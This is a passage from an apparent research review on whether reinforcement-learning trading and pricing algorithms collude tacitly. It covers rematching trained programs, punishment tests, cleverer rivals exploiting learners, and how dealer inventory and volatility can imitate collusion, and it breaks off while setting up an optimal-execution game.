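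The experiment with two model sizes supports this concern. The 32-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models belong to the same family, and developers trained both to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They coordinated almost as well as identical models did. A regulator who counted them as independent systems because they look like different products would have overestimated the diversity of that market.

Over-pruning comes from the way Q-learning works, so it does not require shared data or software. Two firms that both use Q-learning could write their programs independently, train them on different data and still end up too cautious in the same way.

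Shared methods do not make firms identical, however. In Dou and colleagues' noisy market, two programs with the same learning rule but different values of α could earn very different profits. Shared data can also help competition if it helps a firm see that a larger order or a lower price would be profitable. Data about rivals' behaviour poses a more specific risk to competition, because it helps firms detect and punish deviations from collusion.

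Keppo and colleagues cite field evidence from a goods market, a 2024 study of German petrol stations in which Assad and co-authors found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all local competitors adopted it. This fits the idea that similar programs coordinate more easily. One would also expect it if a single station without such software kept undercutting the rest, however similar the other stations' programs were.

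### Differences that trading simulations have yet to isolate

No trading simulation appears to have tested unequal patience. Dou and colleagues changed the discount factor for all speculators at once. If we ignore noise, Keppo and colleagues' first formula gives a minimum discount factor of about 0.53 for two speculators in a full cartel. One speculator below this level would break the cartel, even if the other were very patient. For firms that trade many times a second, the next period's profit is worth almost as much as this period's, so differences in the firms' own patience should matter little. But a program's designers set its discount factor, and they may choose a low one.

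Unequal information among speculators is also unexplored. Dou and colleagues' speculators all know the asset's exact value and see the same past prices. One could test a speculator with a less accurate signal, or pair a program that remembers the last price with one that does not. The second test would show whether price-trigger collusion survives when only one program can punish the other. Pastushkov let traders choose whether to buy information but did not test whether unequal information breaks up coordination.

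Both central studies use only Q-learning for the competing traders, so they don't test mixed algorithms. No trading simulation appears to have had a Q-learner trade against a language-model trader. The tests with separate values of α also don't show what happens when exploration fades at different rates, and varying those rates would be the most direct test of the matched-timing explanation.

Real markets also include human traders. In a presentation at the European Central Bank's forum, Goldstein (2026), who co-wrote the speculator study, said researchers still need to understand how humans and AI algorithms trade against each other. According to Goldstein, initial theoretical work suggests that humans may still have an advantage in many cases.

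## What happens when trained algorithms meet new or cleverer rivals?

Competing firms normally train their trading programs separately, so the programs first meet in the market. They may also face people or opponent-aware programs there. Most experiments that pair a trained program with a rival it did not train against study product pricing.

### Changing partners

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' product-pricing game. Each program chose one of 20 prices based on both sellers' previous prices. After more than a million rounds of training, the average Δ was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. The researchers then paired programs from separate training runs, with learning turned off. Δ fell to about zero and did not recover however long the programs played, even though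 costs and demand were unchanged.

Many different patterns of reaction can support the same high price, so two pairs of programs may settle on the same price but return to it by different steps after a price cut. Each program's table contains replies that fit its own partner's steps, and these replies may fail to restore the high price when a new rival responds differently. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this overfitting.

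Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test with 1,024 trained pairs. They used an index based on prices instead of profits, with 0 for the Nash price and 1 for the monopoly price. It averaged 0.669 for programs that had trained together and 0.134 for those that had not. The lower average combines some prices that ended at the lowest level available with others spread over a range well above it.

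High prices can return if the programs keep learning. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that Δ became fairly high again even without exploration, but only after a long time. Calvano and colleagues had also rematched trained programs with learning switched on. Their Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over roughly 40,000 rounds. That many rounds would take 40 trading days for a dealer that observed 1,000 payoffs a day, and about 159 years for a speculator that learned from one expiring option a day. Better algorithms could shorten the recovery. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), programs more advanced than Q-learning reached collusive prices much faster in some runs.

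Collusion did survive a change of partner when Eschenbaum and colleagues simplified the programs' strategies by giving each program only its own last price as input. Δ was high only at some of the higher cost levels, but where it was high, it was practically the same with a new partner as with the training partner.

This follows almost directly from how the programs are designed. A program that has stopped learning and sees only its own last price will set the same sequence of prices whatever its rival does. It cannot punish a rival for undercutting it, so the rival could keep doing so indefinitely. The result shows that high prices can carry over to new partners, but only for programs that are easy to exploit.

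### Does the learned punishment deter cheating?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether the programs' punishments were strong enough to protect the high price. Once one program's table is fixed, finding the most profitable response to it is an ordinary optimisation problem with 225 states, which they solved exactly for every pair.

A single price cut, the deviation Calvano and colleagues had tested, was unprofitable in 92% of pairs of programs. But the best deviation over many rounds raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have gained by changing its strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices last because the programs never try the profitable deviations, rather than because punishment makes deviating unprofitable.

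The programs also reacted to a rival's price increase much as they did to a cut. The rival's price dropped from about 1.78 to 1.51 and then recovered. In nine out of ten pairs, the two tables led back to the same price, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. A return to high prices after a cut is therefore weak evidence that the programs have learned to deter cheating.

Calvano and colleagues had reported a more favourable result, with about half of their pairs in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game along their usual path of prices. The two studies measure the gains from deviation differently, but the larger gain is the relevant one for an opponent-aware rival.

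Dou and colleagues tested only small changes to the low-noise speculators' strategies and found none that raised their profits. An exact search for the best reply, like the one in the product-pricing study, would be a harder test.

### Choosing a strategy before meeting the rival

In the meta-game of *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, each firm prepares to face an unfamiliar rival in a product-pricing market by choosing a type of trained starting policy and how quickly that policy will adapt. Its profit depends on what the other firm chooses.

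The researchers first trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs to get 1,000 starting policies. They sorted these by how much each earned with its training partner and against a rival that played the best reply to it. "Colluding" policies did well with their partners but badly against a best reply. "Robust colluding" policies did well against both. "Less colluding" policies earned little with their partners. Firms then had ten options. They could start with any of the three types and a learning rate α of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, or with random estimates and an α of 0.5.

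The researchers then matched policies from separate training runs and recorded their profits after 10,000 rounds, or about three months if sellers change prices every 15 minutes. From these profits they calculated which choices among the ten options formed a Nash equilibrium.

When both firms had costs of 1, it was an equilibrium for both to choose a colluding policy with fast learning, which gave a Δ of about 0.7. In another equilibrium, firms randomised between this choice and robust colluding policies with slower learning, and Δ was about 0.5. Strangers could therefore collude within a few months, and doing so could be rational.

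The result depended on the market and on what the firms expected of each other:

- When both firms' costs fell to 0.8, undercutting became more attractive and collusion declined.
- When only one firm had the lower cost, it almost always chose a less colluding policy and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found a Δ of about 0.76 with an even larger cost difference, but they gave both firms the same algorithm instead of letting them choose.
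- A horizon of 3,000 rounds, or about a month, gave firms less time to adapt and shifted their choices towards robust policies.
- Collusion was also weaker when the programs started with pessimistic estimates, which represent a belief that the rival is unlikely to cooperate.

Programs that used the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule colluded more with one another than Q-learning programs did, but they were easier to exploit. A Q-learner that started with random estimates was a best reply to most of the UCB programs. Language models also played a smaller game with four prices and 50 rounds. Some pairs kept profits near the cartel level, and one strategy restored cooperation after a long period of competition.

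"Rational" here means best among the options offered. The colluding policies in the first equilibrium belonged to the group that does worst against a best reply, and the firms could not choose an exact best reply. A firm that could work one out would have had more reason to deviate. The researchers also assumed that each firm knows its rival's costs, which is unlikely for trading firms that keep their methods and information private.

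### Programs trained in separate simulators

Dou and colleagues say that hedge funds often train their programs in simulated markets. If so, live trading is more like facing new rivals than continuing to train, and how much of the profit remains should depend on its source.

Over-pruning should persist when rivals change, because a speculator that has learned to avoid large orders will avoid them whoever else is trading. The dealers' high prices should also persist at first, because even the lower of two quotes from different runs would be above the competitive price. Prices would start to change once the more expensive dealer gave up a price that brought it no sales.

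Price-trigger strategies are less certain to survive, because they work only if the speculators punish and forgive in compatible ways. The product-pricing results suggest that separately trained programs often fail to do this. Speculators may do somewhat better, since they all watch the same market price instead of each other's choices. Separately trained programs could also learn similar triggers if every run goes through the phases Dou and colleagues describe. Pairing speculators from different runs in the low-noise market would test this.

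Training against several partners could weaken coordination from the start. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) randomly assigned product-pricing programs to keep one partner or change partners repeatedly during training. Keeping one partner raised Δ, averaged over training, by 0.27, with an increase in all 20 comparisons. In a follow-up with plain Q-learning programs, one permanent partner raised Δ by 0.23, but about three raised it by only 0.05, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

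The effect also appeared when programs could not see their rivals' prices and so could not punish a price cut. Arslan and colleagues suggest that two programs that meet repeatedly learn from the same sequence of prices. When one tries a high price, the other earns more at whatever price it is charging, so their estimates can rise together without either reacting to the other. The researchers' tests were consistent with this explanation but did not establish it.

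A platform where clients request quotes could apply this finding by varying which dealers compete for each trade. An exchange has less control, because the same firms can all quote in the same security every day.

Algorithms trained separately may still collude. Eschenbaum and colleagues worry that specialists at rival firms know each other's methods and may settle on similar designs that let collusion carry over from one partner to another. They therefore advise regulators to watch for coordination over how firms design their algorithms, as well as over the prices the algorithms set.

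### A new firm enters a settled market

When a new dealer enters, the incumbent algorithms have almost stopped exploring, but they still update their estimates for the prices they quote. Suppose two dealers have settled on a price of 5 and a third quotes 4.90. The entrant takes every sale and earns about 0.59 per client. With a learning rate α of 0.01, the incumbents' estimates of what a price of 5 earns fall by half after about 70 clients. They then move to other prices, so entry can restart learning that had effectively ended.

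Even an entrant that matched the price of 5 could disturb the two incumbents. Each of the three dealers would earn about 0.20 per client, whereas each incumbent had earned 0.30 before. That drop could make another price look more profitable to an incumbent. If it moved to a higher price, it would sell nothing and its profit estimate for that price would fall too, so it would have to keep searching.

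Incumbents have little reason to collude with an entrant that is still exploring. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* points out that no collusive strategy can be the best reply to a rival that sets prices at random, because punishment would not change what the rival does next. Until the entrant becomes more predictable, the incumbents learn to compete against it.

In the speculators' game, with orders again measured in units of (v − v̄)/λ, two speculators in a full cartel each trade 1/4. If they don't react to an entrant, its best order is also 1/4. Three orders of 1/4 are the Nash outcome for three speculators. A single rational entrant would therefore make this market fully competitive, even if the two over-pruning incumbents kept their orders the same.

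Incumbents that use price triggers would react, because the entrant's order moves the price further than if both incumbents returned to Nash trading. If each incumbent responded by trading 1/3, the entrant's best order would fall to 1/6 and its profit from 1/16 to 1/36, in units of (v − v̄)²/λ. A strategy that punishes cheating could therefore also discourage entry. But if the entrant stayed, the price would keep passing the trigger, and the incumbents would lose the extra profit they earned by trading cautiously.

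### A cleverer speculator

Now suppose there are only two speculators, and one of them understands how the other behaves. With orders x₁ and x₂, the first speculator's profit in units of (v − v̄)²/λ is:

profit = x₁ · (1 − x₁ − x₂)

A trader that knows its rival will order x₂ does best by ordering (1 − x₂)/2. Against a cautious rival that orders 1/4, the best reply is 3/8, the same as for the cheating cartel member discussed earlier, and the rival earns less than the Nash profit.

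Another approach is to trade heavily and wait for the rival to adapt. If the clever speculator commits to an order x, an adapting rival eventually trades (1 − x)/2. The clever speculator then earns x(1 − x)/2, which is highest when x is 1/2. At that order it earns 1/8, the same as a cartel member, while its rival trades 1/4 and earns 1/16.

| Situation | Orders | Profits | Price movement towards true value | Δ |
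|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/8 and 1/8 | 50% | 1 |
| Nash | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/9 and 1/9 | 67% | 0 |
| Best reply to a cautious rival | 3/8 and 1/4 | 9/64 and 3/32 | 62.5% | 0.44 |
| Commitment against an adapting rival | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/8 and 1/16 | 75% | −1.25 |

The best reply mostly shifts profit from the rival to the clever speculator. Total trading stays below the Nash level, and the price remains less accurate than under competition. The Δ of 0.44 looks like moderate collusion, although one of the two speculators would be better off competing.

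Commitment pushes total trading above the Nash level. The clever speculator earns as much as it would in a cartel, but other investors get a more accurate price than ordinary competition would give them. Dou and colleagues' baseline could not have produced this outcome, because the largest order available to the programs was only slightly above the Nash order.

Committing to an order of 1/2 also takes patience. Until the rival cuts back from 1/3, the order earns only 1/12, a quarter less than the Nash profit. Against an over-pruning rival that already trades 1/4 and will not react, an order of 3/8 earns more than an order of 1/2.

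Such a rival can be exploited for a long time. Its best reply to an order of 3/8 would be 5/16, but switching to that from 1/4 would raise its average profit by only about 4%. In a noisy market, a program that already undervalues large orders might take a very long time to learn that the larger order is more profitable.

A program that punishes cheating is harder to exploit. In the low-noise market, a Δ of 0.75 corresponds to orders of about 7/24 each. Cheating for one period would then gain about 0.004. If it had a one-third chance of triggering two periods of Nash trading, roughly as in the strategy Dou and colleagues fitted to the programs, the expected loss would be about 0.006. On these figures cheating would be unprofitable, but only by a small margin, and a clever rival could look for orders that fall just short of triggering punishment.

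### A cleverer dealer

Colliard and colleagues simulated a contest between a Q-learning dealer and a sophisticated one in a simplified version of their market, where dealers could quote only whole-number prices from 2 to 8. The sophisticated dealer saw the algorithm's price for each client and knew the average profit each price would bring.

When both dealers were algorithms, they settled on a price of 4 and earned an average of 0.1 each. When an algorithm instead faced a sophisticated dealer that always chose the most profitable immediate response to its price, the algorithm had practically stopped trading after about 10,000 clients. It kept moving among prices from 4 to 8 without finding one that worked, and the sophisticated dealer earned 0.5.

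A more patient strategy earned 0.76. The sophisticated dealer usually quoted 7, the monopoly price, while training the algorithm to quote 8. Whenever the algorithm was about to abandon 8, the dealer matched that price and shared the sale. These occasional profits kept 8 as the algorithm's top-ranked price. The algorithm was quoting 8 at the end of 992 of 1,000 runs.

The profit figures are imprecise because each is an average over only the last client in each of 1,000 runs. If the rest of the market kept its baseline settings, two dealers sharing a price of 4 should earn about 0.21 each, and a dealer selling alone at 7 should earn about 0.69. The same calculation suggests that the two algorithms were hardly overcharging, given the market's large price steps. Either one could undercut the other only by moving to 3, which would reduce its average profit to about 0.12. By these figures, 4 is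 also a Nash price, although Colliard and colleagues give 3 as the only one.

The sophisticated dealer therefore made this market less competitive. Clients paid 7 instead of 4, and the sophisticated dealer took nearly all the profit. Even with the simpler strategy of undercutting the algorithm, it sold at prices above 4. This seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that steady undercutting would drive both dealers to a zero-profit equilibrium.

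In this contest, the sophisticated dealer knows much more than the Q-learner. Liyan Yang (2025), in *Discussion on "Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets"*, objected that a human who knows this much will always win, so nobody would choose the algorithm. The simulation shows what an informed rival can do to a Q-learner, but it doesn't show that human dealers have that information.

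Experiments suggest that people may cooperate with an algorithm instead of exploiting it. Colliard and colleagues cite a 2024 study of product pricing by Tobias Werner, in which people who competed against collusive algorithms adopted the algorithms' behaviour and did not force them to undercut. Cooperating can be sensible when an algorithm punishes deviations but can later return to cooperation. The Q-learned program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), another product-pricing experiment, behaved this way, charging the competitive price after a deviation.

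### High prices without threats

A theoretical result from product pricing shows that a clever seller can keep prices high even against a competent learner. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a seller that uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. The algorithm includes no strategy for punishing rivals.

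They proved that if one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, prices end up above the competitive level. This holds even if the other seller ignores its rival's prices and draws its own from a fixed distribution. They also found a pair of strategies without threats that leads to nearly monopoly prices, and neither seller gains by deviating from it.

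A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and customers pay up to 1 and buy from the cheaper seller. Competition would drive the price to zero. Suppose the strategic seller instead draws a new random price each round, with a probability of 0.37/p of drawing at least p, for any p between 0.37 and 1. The learner earns about 0.37 per round at any price in that range, because a higher price exactly makes up for the lost sales. A slight change in the odds makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The strategic seller then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and also earns about 0.37. Customers pay about 0.74 on average.

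No other fixed price would earn the learner more, so it has made no mistake. The strategic seller could win more sales in the short run by always slightly undercutting the learner, but the learner would then lower its price. Prices stay high because the strategic seller anticipates this and leaves the learner enough profit to keep its price unchanged. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

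### When does cleverness restore competition?

The effect of a clever trader depends largely on how its rival adapts. Speculators choose quantities, and the best reply to a larger order is a smaller one. A speculator that can influence its rival therefore gains by trading more, which makes the market more competitive than at the Nash equilibrium. Dealers, by contrast, choose prices, and an algorithm that learns it can sell at a high price will keep quoting it. A forward-looking dealer gains by encouraging its rival to do so, and prices stay high or rise.

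When the rival does not adapt, the outcome depends on the clever trader's immediate best reply. A speculator who exploits one cautious partner makes the market only somewhat more competitive. A dealer whose rival keeps its price at 5 would charge 4.90 and take all the sales, so clients would save very little.

The number of clever traders also matters. A single sophisticated dealer can profit by training an algorithm to quote 8 and then selling at 7. Two such dealers would each have a reason to undercut the other, which in theory would bring the price down to the competitive level whatever the algorithm quoted. Two speculators that both tried to commit to an order of 1/2 would do even worse, because together they would move the price to the asset's true value and earn nothing.

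## Does the result appear with realistic order flow and dealer inventories?

Both central experiments use very simple markets. The speculators start each period holding nothing, and the dealers never have a position to manage. These markets omit several features of real trading:

- Orders arrive at irregular times, on both the buying and the selling side, and respond to the quoted prices. The speculator model has random noise orders, but they ignore the price.
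- Dealers carry inventory. A dealer who buys from one client holds the asset until another client wants it, and loses money if the price falls in the meantime.
- Most assets last longer than one period, so a trader who already owns one gains when its price rises.
- Exchanges usually fill orders at the same price in order of arrival, so traders compete for a place in the queue as well as on price.

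Realistic order flow and dealer inventories could raise or lower profits. A dealer with unwanted stock has a reason to cut prices, which helps competition. But gains and losses on that stock also make profits noisier, which makes undercutting harder to learn.

### Dealers who learn to manage an inventory

Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, simulated dealers who answer clients' requests for quotes. Buy and sell requests arrive at random, and each goes to every dealer. The dealers quote prices as a distance, in basis points (hundredths of a percent), from a market price that moves randomly. A dealer with a better quote is more likely to win the trade, but not certain to.

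Each dealer can hold at most five units, or owe at most five, and pays a cost of 0.005q² per unit of time for holding q units. If V(q) is the value of all future profits to a dealer with q units, then selling one unit at a distance δ above the market price brings:

gain from a sale = δ + V(q − 1) − V(q)

V(q − 1) is higher than V(q) for a dealer with a large stock, because holding one unit less reduces risk. Such a dealer may sell below the market price. A dealer with no stock takes on risk by selling, so it needs a higher price to compensate.

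Both benchmarks include this cost. In the Nash benchmark, dealers maximise long-run profit after holding costs, and their quotes can depend only on their own inventory, so they can't punish each other. The cartel knows every dealer's inventory, so part of its advantage may come from steering each trade to the dealer who needs it most rather than from overcharging.

Cont and Xiong trained two dealers by deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace the table of estimates. One network set a dealer's quotes and another estimated the resulting profit. Each dealer saw only its own inventory, quotes and results. Cont and Xiong ran the training 100 times, for 250,000 requests each time.

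The dealers learned to manage their inventories sensibly, asking less for the asset when they held more of it and keeping their positions close to zero. But they quoted wider spreads than the Nash benchmark at every inventory level, and wider than the cartel benchmark at most levels. They made higher profits than Nash dealers would have made in the same simulation.

Quotes above the cartel level suggest a problem with the comparison, since a cartel would earn less by charging more. The benchmarks assume that clients can reject every quote, but in the training simulation one of the dealers always won the trade unless its inventory was at the limit. Two dealers who both raised their quotes therefore lost almost no business. A rough calculation from the study's demand function, leaving out inventory, puts the competitive quote below 0.9 basis points when clients can reject every quote and at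 about 1.1 when they can't. Some of the apparent excess therefore comes from this difference between the benchmarks and the training simulation.

Cont and Xiong first trained the networks to copy a monopolist, which also favoured high prices. When they doubled the length of training, quotes stayed at the same level, so the dealers were probably not just slow to move away from that starting point.

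With three, five or ten dealers, quotes were lower than with two but stayed above the Nash benchmark at most inventory levels. Adding dealers beyond three did not clearly lower quotes further, which Cont and Xiong attribute to insufficient training. Dealers in larger groups also reacted more strongly to their inventory. A dealer holding the maximum of five units asked 0.47 basis points above the market price when there were two dealers, and 1.35 basis points below it when there were ten.

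Cont and Xiong defined tacit collusion by prices alone and did not test for punishment. Each of their trained dealers set quotes in response only to its own inventory, so it could hardly have punished rivals. The same is true of the memoryless dealers in Colliard and colleagues' study.

### When is a wide spread an excess profit?

A dealer's spread has to cover losses to better-informed clients and the cost of holding inventory. A researcher who leaves that second cost out of the competitive benchmark will count compensation for risk as collusion, and will appear to find more collusion in riskier assets even if every dealer competes fully.

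Dealers can quote wide spreads without earning high profits. In Cont and Xiong's ten-dealer market, they mostly quoted above the Nash benchmark, but their rewards after holding costs were negative for most of the training.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, measured the share of the spread that risk can explain. They simulated ten learning dealers, who each set their quotes one to seven ticks from a reference price, a distance called the half-spread. The market switches between a quiet state, where the reference price typically moves by 0.75 ticks at a time, and a volatile one, where it moves by 4. Each order has a 0.80 probability of coming from a better-informed trader, and dealers incur a penalty for holding inventory.

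In one of Wu and colleagues' comparison markets, clients paid nearly the same average half-spread in the quiet state (6.35 ticks) as in the volatile state (6.31 ticks), but dealers' profits were very different. Wu and colleagues calculated the half-spread at which dealers would just cover their losses to informed traders and their inventory costs. Almost all of the half-spread was profit in the quiet state, while about 40% of it, or roughly 2.5 ticks, only covered those losses and costs in the volatile state.

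Most of this cost came from informed traders. If price shocks follow a normal distribution, the study's settings imply that informed trading costs dealers about 0.5 ticks per unit in the quiet state and 2.6 in the volatile state. Inventory adds only about 0.1. Inventory could matter much more where dealers wait longer for an offsetting order, as in the market for a rarely traded bond.

The break-even level is also lower than the Nash benchmark. When clients respond only gradually to a better price, as in Cont and Xiong's market, competing dealers still make a profit. Dealers' profits are therefore supra-competitive only if they exceed what those dealers would earn in Nash equilibrium.

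Even the correct formula includes an inventory penalty that outsiders can't observe. Researchers choose this penalty in a simulation, but a real dealer's aversion to risk depends on its capital, its other positions and its managers. A very cautious dealer could post the same quotes as one that is overcharging. To tell them apart, a regulator would need data on the firm's positions and would still have to judge how much caution is reasonable.

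### How volatility can imitate collusion

Spreads can widen together in a fully competitive market without any inventory cost. Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, analysed a one-shot game in which two or more dealers each quote a buying and a selling price. A single trader knows the asset's value V and must trade. The trader buys if V is above the midpoint m between the best quotes, and sells if it is below. In equilibrium, dealers earn nothing on either side:

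selling price = average of V when V is above m

buying price = average of V when V is below m

The midpoint between these two prices must equal m. Suppose V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The dealers then sell at 0.75 and buy at 0.25, a spread of 0.5. If V ranges only from 0.25 to 0.75, the prices are 0.625 and 0.375, and the spread is 0.25. Halving the volatility halves the spread, while profit stays at zero. Onger and Foscari proved that the spread is proportional to volatility whenever the distribution of values is stretched or shrunk without changing its shape.

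When volatility rises, all dealers widen their quotes at the same time. A test for collusion based only on prices could wrongly flag this as coordination. Controlling for volatility would help, but a regulator would still need to know how much volatility would widen spreads under competition.

Onger and Foscari also proved that if all dealers use learning algorithms with no internal regret, the pattern of market prices over time approaches the competitive range as the tick size shrinks towards zero. An algorithm has no internal regret if switching from one quote to another in every round where it used the first would not, in the long run, have noticeably raised its average profit. The proof also requires the distribution of values to be fairly regular.

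Onger and Foscari's result is the strongest for competition among the more realistic markets, but it depends heavily on the algorithm. Colliard and colleagues' Q-learning dealers approached competitive prices as the tick shrank only when they also explored more. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so clients could overpay for a long time first. It also requires every dealer to use a no-regret algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed for product pricing that a strategic seller can keep prices high against a no-regret learner. Onger and Foscari's dealers have no inventory to manage, and the study did not need a punishment test because the dealers end up with no excess profit to protect.

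### Orders that ignore the best price

The way orders were split in Wu and colleagues' main experiment explains the dealers' wide quotes more simply than collusion does. Dealers quoted more than six ticks, out of a maximum of seven, but the trading venue normally split clients' orders equally among all ten dealers, whatever they quoted. A dealer who cut its price got no extra business, so its best choice was the widest quote available. Seven ticks is therefore the Nash outcome in those periods, and the dealers' high profits were not supra-competitive. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this design weakens ordinary price competition.

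The experiment tested whether the venue could restore some competition by routing orders differently. In about one decision in five, the venue announced that up to half of the orders would favour tighter quotes. A dealer who undercut nine rivals by three ticks then received roughly half of all orders instead of a tenth.

The link between a dealer's own quote and the orders it received mattered most. When Wu and colleagues reassigned the extra orders to other dealers, so that a tight quote no longer brought its owner more business, the cost to clients in the quiet state rose by 0.224 ticks. The timing of the intervention had a smaller effect. Concentrating it in quiet periods, rather than timing it randomly, lowered the quiet-state cost by 0.040 ticks but raised the volatile-state cost by 0.131. Overall, clients paid slightly more and dealers earned slightly more.

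Even a small share of price-sensitive clients might change the dealers' incentives. Suppose only 5% of orders follow the best quote and all ten dealers quote 7. Under the study's routing formula, a dealer who moved to 6 would receive about 14% of orders instead of 10%, and earn about 18% more before risk costs. When Wu and colleagues tested shares of 5% and 10%, concentrating the intervention in quiet periods did lower the average cost to clients, but by less than 0.01 ticks.

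Theirs is the only one of the four studies that directly tests for punishment. They forced one dealer to undercut the others briefly and compared 400 pairs of runs that matched except for this undercutting. Wide spreads returned within ten decisions in about 96% of cases. The rivals' quotes barely changed, and neither the undercutter's orders nor its later rewards fell detectably.

This agrees with the explanation that the dealers had no reason to compete, but it is weak evidence about markets where dealers do have a reason to compete. When orders are split equally, undercutting doesn't hurt rivals, and rivals can't take orders from the undercutter by cutting their own prices. A test in a market where most orders go to the best quote would give better evidence on whether these dealers can learn to punish undercutting.

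### When both sides already own the asset

Prices can also become distorted when assets are long-lived. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models two learning agents on opposite sides of a market rather than as competitors. The maker decides how strongly each purchase or sale moves the price, and the taker decides how much to trade. Both hold cash and shares, cannot borrow or sell short, and try to increase the total market value of their holdings.

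Suppose each side owns 10 shares priced at 100. The taker buys one more share, which moves the price to 105, and pays 105 for it. The trade itself brings neither side a profit, because the share is now expected to be worth what the taker paid. But each side's original 10 shares have gained 5 each, so both are 50 richer on paper. In general:

expected gain = expected price rise × shares already owned

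Both sides therefore want the price to rise. Foscari and colleagues compare the market price with a fundamental price that receives the same random shocks but ignores the effect of trades. The average growth of the gap between them, measured in logarithms, is:

drift = φ · log(1 + a) + (1 − φ) · log(1 − b)

Here φ is the probability that the taker buys, a is the proportional price rise after a purchase and b the proportional fall after a sale. If a and b are both 25%, the drift is positive only when more than about 56% of trades are purchases. If sales don't move the price, any purchases push it up. The learning agents in the simulations found this second solution. Sales stopped moving the price, while purchases continued to raise it.

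Foscari and colleagues proved that a positive drift makes overpricing grow without limit. They also proved that learning agents reach strategies that produce this drift in finite time if their updates make progress on average and are not too noisy. A standard method that adjusts each strategy in small steps towards higher rewards meets this condition when random errors don't outweigh its progress. Agents that care about long-run wealth have the same incentive as agents that look only one step ahead.

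The proofs rely on several strong assumptions. The two sides together must own a positive number of shares. The taker learns how much to trade, but its probability of buying is fixed. Every trade takes place at the price it creates, and the agents value their whole portfolio at that price without having to sell it. A real fund that pushed up the price of its own holdings would probably push it down again when it tried to sell them.

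The model predicts no overpricing when total holdings are zero, as in prediction markets, where one trader's gain is another's loss. The same applies to options, Dou and colleagues' example of a short-lived asset, so this mechanism can't explain the speculators' profits.

This result isn't collusion in either of the senses used so far, because raising the price is already each side's best choice in a single round. Neither side gains by deviating, so there is nothing to punish. Foscari and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, not a prediction that real prices will rise without limit. It matters here mainly because it shows that a price can be too high for reasons unrelated to weak competition between traders.

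### How close are these markets to real ones?

None of the four studies fitted its market to real order data. Cont and Xiong chose their arrival rates, holding costs and demand function. Foscari and colleagues assumed that price impact grows with the square root of trade size, a pattern from empirical research, but did not estimate their model. Wu and colleagues used ABIDES, a simulator that processes a market's individual messages, and trained their risk score on records the simulator produced. Onger and Foscari's market is purely theoretical.

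| Feature | Cont and Xiong | Wu and colleagues | Foscari and colleagues | Onger and Foscari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory carried between trades | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better-informed clients | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clients trade less if all quotes widen | In the benchmarks, not in training | No | Trade size is limited by price impact | No |
| Competition for a place in a queue | No | No | No | No |
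| Fitted to real orders | No | No | No | No |

The third row matters most for the size of the excess. In all three studies where dealers compete for clients, the dealers could widen their quotes together without losing trades, at least while they were learning. The cartel price in these studies therefore depends on the widest quote the researchers allow, not on what clients will pay. Clients in Colliard and colleagues' simpler market can refuse to buy, which is more realistic.

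The simulated dealers also have limited ways to manage inventory. Wu and colleagues' dealers must set their buying and selling prices the same distance from a reference price, so they can't attract buyers by lowering only their selling price, as Cont and Xiong's dealers learned to do. None of the four studies lets dealers pass unwanted stock to one another or offset it in another market. Either option would reduce the cost of holding inventory and therefore the competitive spread.

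The gap is larger for speculators, because none of these studies includes several informed traders competing over an asset that lasts for many periods. In such a market, a speculator could spread an order over time, and each trade would reveal part of its information to rivals. Pastushkov's hundred traders carry their wealth from one period to the next, but they trade through a single auction and have no information about longer-term value to exploit gradually. Programs that compete to sell a large holding do trade over several periods, but their objective is to limit their own price impact, not to profit from private information. It is therefore still unknown whether price-trigger strategies or over-pruning would persist when speculators can hold their positions.

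## Do deep-learning and language-model traders reach the same outcome?

Researchers favour table-based Q-learning partly because they can read every estimate and change one setting at a time. Its main drawback is the size of the table. The speculators in Dou and colleagues' baseline needed 3,100 rows to account for one past price, and would have needed more than two quadrillion to account for nine.

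In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network calculates the estimates instead. An update after one order also shifts the estimates for similar orders, including those the program has stopped placing. This could correct over-pruning, or it could spread the error if one bad loss lowers the estimates for all large orders. A network can also process a long history of prices, which could help a program detect a deviation and punish it.

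Deep-learning dealers have quoted wider spreads than the Nash benchmark, but they could not see their rivals' past quotes. Trade execution is a better setting for testing the effect of memory, because researchers have trained networks with and without memory in nearly the same market.

### A race to sell

A fund that sells a large holding lowers the price as it sells, so it usually splits the sale into many smaller trades. If another fund is selling the same asset, each fund's trades also lower the price the other gets. The studies below model this with a framework that Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published in 2000.

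Two traders each hold 100 shares, priced at $10, and must sell them all within ten periods. In each period one sells v shares and the other sells w. If S is the price before they trade, then in the most common version of the game:

price received = S − 0.002 · (v + w)

next price = S − 0.001 · (v + w) + random change

The first effect disappears after the trade, and the second is permanent. Each trader tries to minimise its cost, which is the holding's initial value of $1,000 minus the cash it receives. When both follow the same schedule, each one's average cost in dollars is:

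cost = 10 + 0.003 · (sum of its ten squared trades)

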